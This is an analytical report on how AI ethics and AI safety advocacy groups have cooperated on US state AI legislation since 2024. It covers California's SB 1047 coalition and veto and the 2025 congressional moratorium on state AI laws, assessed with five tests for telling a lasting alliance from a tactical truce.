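# Cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety groups on state AI laws since 2024

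## The two camps, and how to tell an alliance from a truce

AI ethics groups and AI safety groups are advocacy organisations that press American lawmakers to regulate artificial intelligence. AI ethics groups work mainly on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment of workers. They include civil-rights organisations and groups that study algorithmic harm. AI safety groups work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including human extinction. For years the two camps distrusted each other, and each suspected the other of drawing lawmakers' attention to the wrong problem. But since 2024 many of them have backed the same state bills and opposed the same federal attempts to override state AI laws.

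The bills come in two main kinds. Frontier bills put duties on developers of the most powerful AI models to prevent catastrophic harm, as California's SB 1047 tried to do in 2024. Automated decision bills cover software that makes or shapes decisions about people, for instance on jobs, housing, credit or health care. They mainly target algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified unequal treatment or outcomes that such software causes for protected groups. On their own, AI safety groups would push frontier bills and AI ethics groups would push automated decision bills, so a group's support for the other camp's bill needs explaining. It could be a sign of rapprochement, which here means cooperation that outlasts a shared opponent because each side has adopted some of the other's aims. It could also be a tactical truce, in which the groups cooperate against a shared opponent without changing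 their own aims.

### Who belongs to which camp

The AI ethics camp includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the DAIR Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google. The safety camp includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

The two camps have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about what a machine far more intelligent than people might do, and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and work do the most good. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When something goes wrong, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified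 objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an old injustice that the system repeats at scale.

Their money comes from different places too. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc estimates external funding for AI safety research at roughly $110–130 million in 2024, about 60% of it from one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Ethics work relied on smaller grants from universities, government agencies and progressive foundations until October 2025, when ten foundations announced $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. Both figures are one blogger's tallies, and they aren't directly comparable because the $500 million also covers education, culture and labour.

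Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think the two camps disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety people generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics people put the chance of that in the foreseeable future near zero. This difference affects how urgent each camp considers the matter, what rules it finds proportionate, and whether it believes the person raising the alarm is sincere. The camps' values also differ. The safety agenda leans utilitarian and counts future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to people who already carry most of the burdens.

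Bristow and colleagues also insist that two camps are too few, and there is some evidence for that. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Those answers do not divide neatly into two groups. Some campaigning organisations also fit neither camp. Tech accountability groups campaign against the power of large technology companies, whatever the harm, and a few linking groups formally support bills from both camps.

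### The quarrel up to 2024

The dispute is older than ChatGPT, but it became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the team behind that paper responded in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023) on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the team, criticised the letter more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign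 citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads were among those who signed it. The editors of *Nature* responded to such warnings with a plea to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess such risks in public, quotes that plea and disputes it.

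Bristow and colleagues set out several parts of the distraction charge that AI ethics advocates made in these years. The advocates argued that talk of extinction uses up finite attention, talent and grants. They said it also benefits companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and the harm it does today sounds small. They objected, too, to who was speaking, describing them as a fairly uniform group of well-off, highly educated white men who would not be harmed by AI until everybody else was. Some ethics researchers had lost their positions for raising problems inside companies that later spent freely on safety. AI safety advocates complained in turn that ethics advocates dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI with ridicule instead of argument. To someone who expects catastrophe, working only on biased algorithms seems futile.

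Party politics made this worse. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, observed that the labour, racial and environmental harms that ethicists focus on are also concerns of the American left, while many on the safety side are closer to techno-libertarians or national-security hawks.

The standard reply to the distraction charge was that both sides were fighting the wrong opponent. Transformer's 2024 article *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the safety community, concedes that safety groups were spending more on lobbying, but argues that technology companies were spending far more, with the aim of having no rules at all. It also points out that Nick Clegg of Meta had urged people to drop "speculative future risks" and attend to current problems, so talk of present harm can serve a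 company just as talk of extinction can. Arnold and Toner add that a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

This reply combines two arguments. The first is that the camps face the same lobbyists, which gives them reason to cooperate only while the lobbyists are there. That is a truce. The second is that both harms have the same source, companies that answer to nobody for what they build. Someone who accepts this second argument has a reason to care about the other camp's problem for its own sake. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* comes close to it from the ethics side, claiming that work on present concerns also counters the longer-term risks. By 2024 many people were making the first argument, but it is much harder to tell how many advocates had accepted the second.

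### How far apart the researchers are

Nobody has measured the distance between the advocacy groups themselves, but two teams have measured it among researchers.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, filtering first with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and then with a language model. They counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it had keywords from only one list; 609 papers (9.5%) had keywords from both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two such papers and found that 83.1% of ties joined two people from the same camp. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers taken alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

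The 83.1% figure makes the divide look sharper than it is, because the study classifies 51% of those 4,564 authors as having a mixed record. The three percentages are arithmetically consistent if every counted tie joins two people who each carry one of the two labels, so the mixed authors seem to have been either left out or counted towards one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps: 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through the top 5% of authors (5% of papers, according to the abstract). But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration is a feature of co-authorship in general. There is clearer evidence of a real but moderate separation in the share of safety–ethics pairs connected by a chain of five co-authorships or fewer, which is 16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

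Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked a different question: when people in one field write, what do they do with the other field? Their 1,775 ethics papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences, and their 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection plus the output of 35 laboratories and individuals. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two, and the scores sort the papers into four modes:

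| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | little or no engagement with the other field | 95.4% of all |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | both sets of concerns side by side, hard questions avoided | 72 |
| Critical bridging | disagreements spelled out, joint work where possible | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | direct attempts to discredit the other side | 32 |

Open hostility is very rare in print, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Safety papers more often take one of the two friendlier approaches. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

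Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring behind the 95.4% figure can only detect silence, and a technical paper on noisy data has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The human check is also weaker than the final agreement figures suggest. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive.

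Still, the four modes are useful for thinking about politics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh remark that compartmentalised coexistence lets groups present a united front to regulators without settling their differences, and that it invites each side to use the other's concerns as rhetorical cover. That describes a tactical truce fairly well. Papers are also limited evidence about lobbying, because writing one together takes months, while two organisations that have never spoken can sign the same letter in an afternoon.

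### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Much of the bad feeling rests on a causal claim that can be checked. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) analyze the distraction argument step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. They doubt that the talk causes the hype, because a simpler explanation fits the facts. ChatGPT brought the interest and the money, and the boom then made more people worry about extinction. It is also not obvious that hype leads to neglect of present harms, since companies have their own reasons to worry about immediate harms that damage their brands.

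*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests a related claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of bringing each about, in the second they rated how likely each was and how large its impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

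The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though it should have fallen if concern about one kind of harm displaces concern about the other. The 0.12 rise did not survive the statistical correction for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. The distraction hypothesis got its only support, and that was borderline, in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale (corrected p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce that drop and found a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

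Ordinary people therefore seem able to worry about more than one AI risk at a time. But the experiment measured how survey participants felt after reading five headlines, and most AI ethics advocates were more worried about foundation budgets, committee schedules and who gets invited to the White House. No one has run an experiment on those. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's work with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

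For state governments there is at least a rough indication. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research papers on human–computer interaction and related subjects. Half of the state reports raise unequal performance across groups, against 17% of the papers. Only 13% of the reports mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, against 57% of the papers. Whatever was happening in Washington, extinction had not pushed bias off the agenda in the states, and on these numbers safety groups had the better claim to neglect. (Nobody can say what the reports would have contained if the extinction debate had never taken place.)

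### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree this deeply can still want the same law. Well before the quarrel peaked, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed in *Bridging the Gap* that the two camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement in which the parties settle on a practical measure and leave aside why it is right. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what they have made possible.

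Arnold and Toner recommend independent audits of AI companies to both camps, and each camp could support them for its own reasons. A safety group wants the auditor to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, while a civil-rights group wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects qualified black applicants. Neither needs to share the other's fear to agree that companies shouldn't audit themselves. The same is true of Arnold and Toner's other suggestions: more AI expertise in government, better measurement of AI risks, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure duties, and clear liability for harm.

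Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is brittle, because the parties never worked out where it ends and may find out suddenly when a new question comes up. It is also a stopgap, and it can cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless version settles on a principle so vague ("AI developers should ensure responsible AI development") that everyone can sign it without having to act. Stix and Maas therefore advise staying close to concrete, actionable policies. They cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept a high level of agreement on specific policy goals, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty.

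Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, a political science theory developed in the 1980s, offers a reason to expect some coalitions to last longer than others. In this theory, durable coalitions coordinate regularly and share beliefs about what the problem is and what government should do about it. Members will trade away details to protect those beliefs. Partners who share only short-term interests have less to hold them together once those interests diverge. On this view, the test is whether a camp's idea of the problem has changed, which is difficult to observe directly.

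### What a state bill leaves on the record

Outsiders can see who supports which bill. A legislator, called the bill's author in California, introduces it. A policy committee holds a hearing, may amend the text, and votes. Often a second committee examines the cost before the full chamber votes. In nearly every state, a second chamber then repeats this process. Once both chambers agree on the same text, the governor signs or vetoes it, and legislatures seldom override a veto.

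In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which means formally promoting it and helping to draft it. Any organisation can also write to a committee to support or oppose a bill. Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that names the organisations that wrote in. The list of supporters, known as the registered support, is the best evidence available of which groups took the same side, because a group has to make an effort to get onto it. However, the list records positions on only one version of the bill at one date, and a group that liked the April text may dislike the August amendments. It also gives a two-person non-profit the same single line as a large trade union.

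Only a letter of opposition or a public statement shows that a group opposes a bill. Absence from the list of supporters can have other causes. A civil-rights group missing from the list for a frontier AI bill may disapprove of it, or may have spent that week on a housing bill. Small organisations cannot follow every bill, and American charities ration their lobbying because the law limits it. Some groups miss the deadline, some want amendments before they commit, and some leave a bill to allies who know the subject better.

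The prospect of federal preemption also brings the camps together. Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state law or bars states from making it; under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Its effect depends largely on whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A moratorium like the one members of Congress proposed in 2025 goes further, since it would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a period of years. A ceiling or a moratorium can block both frontier laws and discrimination laws, so both camps have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of each other. A joint letter against preemption is therefore, on its own, little evidence that their relationship has changed.

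### Five tests

The five tests below are original to this report. They combine Stix and Maas's account of how such agreements fail with the idea that lasting coalitions need shared beliefs, and they concern conduct that leaves a public record.

- *Breadth.* Do new kinds of groups sign, beyond the organisations that always sign? This is the easiest test to pass, because a signature is cheap and a common threat draws crowds.
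- *Reciprocity.* Does each camp back the other's bills? If civil-rights groups support frontier bills and safety groups never support bills on automated decisions, one side is doing the other a favour.
- *Cost.* Does a camp refuse a deal that would be good for itself because the deal would hurt its partner? The obvious case is a federal law with strong frontier rules that also cancels state discrimination laws. A safety group that turned it down for the sake of the discrimination laws would be paying a real price.
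- *Shared content.* Do the demands of each camp appear in the text of the bill, as duties that somebody can enforce? This guards against agreement on vague principles.
- *Persistence.* Do the groups go on cooperating when no common threat is in view?

The tests of cost and persistence best distinguish an alliance from a truce, because a purely tactical partner has no reason to pass either. They are also the hardest to observe. A camp can refuse a tempting deal only if somebody offers one, and federal threats to state AI laws have come in such quick succession since 2025 that there has been little chance to see whether cooperation lasts without them. Breadth and shared content are consistent with either an alliance or a truce, and reciprocity is stronger evidence than those two but weaker than cost and persistence. Each case below ends with its results on these tests, and a result is left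 open where a camp had no occasion to pass or fail.

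## California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, in February 2024. It was meant to prevent disasters such as the use of AI to create mass-casualty weapons or attack infrastructure. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill began as a project of AI safety groups with one outside partner. By the time it reached the governor, trade unions, actors and women's organisations supported it too, but AI ethics groups mostly did not get involved.

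### What the bill required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times the amount used for any model at the time, and other models that developers could expect to perform as well as those. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists the harms the bill aimed to prevent: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount from a model doing things that would be crimes if a person did them, and threats of comparable severity.

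Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out that the model would make any of these harms significantly easier, and certify that finding under penalty of perjury. Committee staff expected that most developers would be unable to rule this out. Those that could not had to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that specified their tests. They could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of disaster remained. They also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and let employees take concerns to the attorney general.

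The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. A court could award damages or order the model shut down or deleted, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The bill changed considerably in the legislature. By June it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that amendments that month removed developers' option to certify themselves as exempt from the rules. The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. People who publish open models had objected to the shutdown duty, which the committee limited to copies that the developer controls. In August Wiener dropped the proposed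 state division that would have overseen developers but kept a Board of Frontier Models. He also replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

The August changes answered complaints from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". They did nothing for the business lobby. In its *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill and that the country needed a national approach. The Assembly nevertheless passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (Other counts differ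 by a vote.)

### The first 41 supporters

SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that first campaigned against algorithmic bias. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group concerned with how the economy distributes wealth and power. It appears in the official lists under the name of its national parent, Economic Security Project Action.

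The Senate committee's April list of supporters has 41 names, including the sponsors. Nearly all the others are AI safety organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and student alignment groups at Harvard and MIT, or technology firms and investors. The clearest exceptions are Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of progressive activists, and a district council of ironworkers. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, also works on bias and privacy and comes closest to being an AI ethics group. The committee wrote in its summary that the bill had the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but the ironworkers are the only labour organisation listed.

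By 18 June the list had 39 names. New names included the Californian branch of SEIU, a large service workers' union, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. Five names had been dropped, including the ironworkers, ForHumanity and the Future of Life Institute. Some of these organisations may not have written a new letter for the new committee, so their absence is weak evidence that they had stopped supporting the bill. Imbue, an AI start-up, was also missing in June, but *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it among the bill's supporters at the end.

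In June 2024, after the Senate had passed the bill 32–1, its registered supporters were still mostly AI safety groups and sympathetic companies. Two or three organisations from outside this circle had joined in about eleven weeks.

### Fair prices and a public supercomputer

Two parts of the bill had little to do with catastrophic risk but fit the aims of Economic Security. The group told the Senate committee that AI was "inarguably among America's most concentrated markets". It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and also owned businesses that supply those services or build on them. It said the companies could therefore give favoured partners better prices, which left independent start-ups at a disadvantage.

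The bill would have required anyone selling access to a covered model or a large computing cluster to publish a uniform price list. It also would have barred sellers from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct when setting prices or granting access. "Discrimination" here refers to how a company treats its customers, not to algorithmic discrimination. The pricing rule was still in the bill in June.

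The other part was CalCompute, a state-owned computing cluster that start-ups, researchers and community groups could use. To show the need for it, the Senate committee's staff cited *Washington Post* figures that Meta was aiming for 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. CalCompute had some connection to safety, because its planners' first task was to study how to deploy large models safely. Researchers who depend on a company's computers are also badly placed to check its claims.

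The best available account of how these provisions ended up in a bill about bioweapons comes from Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and talked to anonymous members of the campaign. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute and writes that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to merge its wish list with that of the safety groups. His account is second-hand and tentative, but it describes an ordinary legislative trade in which each partner gets its own section of the bill.

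The partners also seem to have taken up each other's arguments. The Future of Life Institute warned the Senate committee that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the companies it was supposed to counterbalance could influence it, and asked for limits on donors and a preference for public money. In the same letter, it argued for independent audits by saying that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, greeted the Assembly vote by saying that Big Tech had "run roughshod over safety" for decades. The request about donors went further than borrowing an ally's vocabulary, because a safety group was trying to improve a provision that its partner had brought.

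Some critics of the rest of the bill also supported CalCompute. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed SB 1047, praised CalCompute.

### Where the AI ethics groups stood

The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the DAIR Institute do not appear in the April or June lists of supporters and opponents. The nine opponents in April were all business groups. In June, 19 groups opposed the bill and two more opposed it unless it was amended. These were also business interests, including the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents suppliers of roadwork equipment.

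Two digital-rights groups did take a position. The June analysis lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, under "support if amended", meaning they would back the bill if its author made certain changes. In its letter of 26 March to the Senate committee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) described SB 1047 as a bill to create CalCompute, which suggests that the public computing cluster was the bill's main appeal to the group.

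No AI ethics group put its reasons for silence on record with the committees, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that software that wrongly denied housing to thousands of people would not have triggered any of the bill's duties unless the damage was comparable to mass casualties. Wiener conceded that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms".

Another likely reason is that AI ethics groups had their own bill to support, AB 2930, which would have barred companies from using or supplying automated decision tools that result in algorithmic discrimination. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) records that AB 2930 passed the Assembly 50–14 in May and was waiting for a Senate committee hearing in August, when SB 1047 needed allies. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also chaired the Assembly committee that rewrote SB 1047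 in June, but there is no sign that the two bills' supporters worked together.

AB 2930, a discrimination bill, divided even its likely supporters. The tech accountability group Consumer Watchdog reported in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that privacy advocates had criticised the bill. The software company Workday appeared to have influenced the original draft, and California's privacy agency hesitated to support it. Groups struggling to get a decent discrimination bill through the Senate had little time for other groups' bills, such as SB 1047. AB 2930 never became law.

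The record does show that AI ethics groups passed up a chance to hurt SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". AI ethics advocates had been making a similar argument in politer terms since 2023, and a letter from one of them would have been very useful to the opposition. In these two lists, only business groups oppose the bill.

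Newsom's veto also drew on ideas similar to those of the AI ethics camp. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data. One of Alexander's sources took this to mean that the state should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint in June, and AB 2930 also aimed to regulate uses. Alexander objects that rules on uses cannot stop a terrorist group from adapting a powerful model, since the group is unlikely to comply with them. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, whose report informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in 2025.

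### Actors and women's groups in September

The coalition grew fastest after the legislature passed the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, had stayed out of the debate until then, but on 9 September it wrote to Newsom urging him to sign. The National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California, also sent letters. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published all three letters and described the groups' reasons.

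SAG-AFTRA's letter covers the risks the bill addressed, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union then describes harms its members had already suffered from AI, deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, and calls SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting them. This overstates the bill's scope, since nothing in it dealt with deepfakes.

In NOW's letter, its president, Christian Nunes, accepted the experts' warnings and argued that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". This argument connects catastrophic risk to equality, a central concern of the AI ethics camp. Nunes also told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her described a race to build "the first independent thinking AI" and warned that it would be too late for guardrails after that. Its founder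 compared the situation to the harm that social media had done to children before anyone regulated it.

On 19 September, a group of organisations sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. A letter from the film and music industries followed on 24 September, with more than 125 signatures according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the bill's supporters eventually included over 180 artists, the state's labour federation and the family group Parents Together. The post also reports more than 4,000 phone calls to the governor's office and a petition with over 7,000 signatures. The petition came from Accountable Tech, a tech accountability group.

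### Would they have backed anything?

The campaign saw this support as proof that people far outside the safety camp wanted the law. Sceptics thought the new supporters disliked AI, or the companies that make it, and would have backed any bill that hurt either.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. In the same passage, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, he advised AI safety groups to avoid an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and to seek narrower measures that technology optimists could accept, such as audits or whistleblower protection. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, had a similar impression of SAG-AFTRA's first letter, but thought the later artists' letter showed more specific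 interest in existential risk.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. In an appeal to Newsom reported by the Daily Dot, the actor Mark Ruffalo mentioned terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes together, and asked the governor not to "bow to the billionaires". NOW's statement after the veto, *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, is stronger evidence. In it, Nunes described the dispute as one over "putting Big Tech on the legal hook for the harm they cause" and said that unregulated AI would "continue" to have devastating consequences. "Continue" implies that the harm had already begun, but SB 1047 was about models that nobody had built yet. NOW seems to have supported the bill as a general law on corporate liability rather than as a law on frontier models.

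SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is harder for sceptics to explain by the union's own grievances. On 17 September, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas of performers at the union's headquarters. SAG-AFTRA had wanted these bills badly and could have stopped there. Instead, its board member Jason George thanked Newsom and kept pushing for SB 1047, comparing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer in an interview with The Verge. George, at least, seems to have been worried about the risk that the bill addressed.

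Even if the sceptics are right that NOW joined mainly to make large technology companies answer for harm, that motive is close to the argument that both kinds of harm have the same source. A partner that believes this argument may well stay after one bill fails, even if it never considers bioweapons again. Consumer Watchdog made a similar argument when it presented SB 1047 as the product-safety check that Facebook never had to pass. Its writer Justin Kloczko drew attention to the technology industry's funding of Democrats in Congress who wanted a veto.

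Alexander writes that he had dismissed socialists' accusations that people like him were stooges for the technology industry as just an insult. After SB 1047, he wondered whether the accusers might have meant it. If they did, he suggests, seeing AI safety advocates stand up to large technology companies may have removed an obstacle to working together. He hoped only to count as a potential ally "of convenience". He quotes the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, which summed up the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", and Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, who said he used to think most claims about AI's disruptive potential were hype but had changed his mind. Both statements came from writers, however, and no AI ethics organisation made a comparable one during the campaign.

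The timing of the September letters also makes them limited evidence of cooperation. They arrived when the text was final and Newsom could only sign or veto it, so the new supporters had no chance to ask for anything in return. NOW and SAG-AFTRA endorsed a bill that others had written, whereas Economic Security had joined early enough to get its provisions included.

### Results on the five tests

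- *Breadth:* passed, but late. New kinds of groups did sign, most of them in the last three weeks. They came from labour, entertainment, the women's movement and tech accountability, and hardly at all from AI ethics.
- *Reciprocity:* not shown. The AI ethics organisations did not register support for the frontier bill by June, and there is no sign that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigned for AB 2930. EFF's conditional support is the closest approach.
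- *Cost:* open. Nobody offered either camp a deal that would have helped it at the other's expense. SAG-AFTRA risked some goodwill by pressing a governor who had just signed its bills, but it is a trade union and belongs to neither camp.
- *Shared content:* partly passed. Economic Security's demands were in the text as a pricing rule and a public institution. The AI ethics camp's demands were not. Even the Board of Frontier Models reserved seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, and none for workers or civil-rights groups.
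- *Persistence:* open. There was no federal threat to state AI laws in view in 2024, but the large technology companies were a common opponent throughout, and the broad version of the coalition was less than three weeks old when Newsom vetoed the bill.

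## The attempts in Congress to block state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1 on 1 July. Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Both times, AI ethics and AI safety groups signed the same letters of protest, along with unions and parents' organisations. Religious conservatives also opposed the ban, and the lobbying that changed senators' votes in July seems to have come mostly from the right.

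### A ban with nothing in return

Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, traces the idea of a ban on state AI laws to the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank that proposed it in 2024. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added the ban to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation* reported that he did so shortly before his committee considered the bill in mid-May. The House passed the package on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, admitted in June that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

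The House text, reproduced in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This covered frontier laws, laws against algorithmic discrimination and child-safety rules for chatbots. No group could expect its cause to be exempt, and none had anything to gain by accepting the ban, since the House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

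People could therefore oppose the ban for many different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collected objections from around the country. The National Conference of State Legislatures, for instance, worried about states' powers, children's privacy and investment in infrastructure.

The first large joint letter went to House leaders on 19 May. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised it, and 141 other organisations signed. The letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), is mostly about harm that AI already does, such as sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, biased decisions in health care, and deepfake pornography. The signatories add the safety camp's concerns at the end of a long sentence, where they warn that unregulated AI could aid cyberattacks on infrastructure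 or the production of biological weapons. They also acknowledge they will "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget package. Stix and Maas would call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and a very easy one to reach, because the signatories only had to agree on what to reject.

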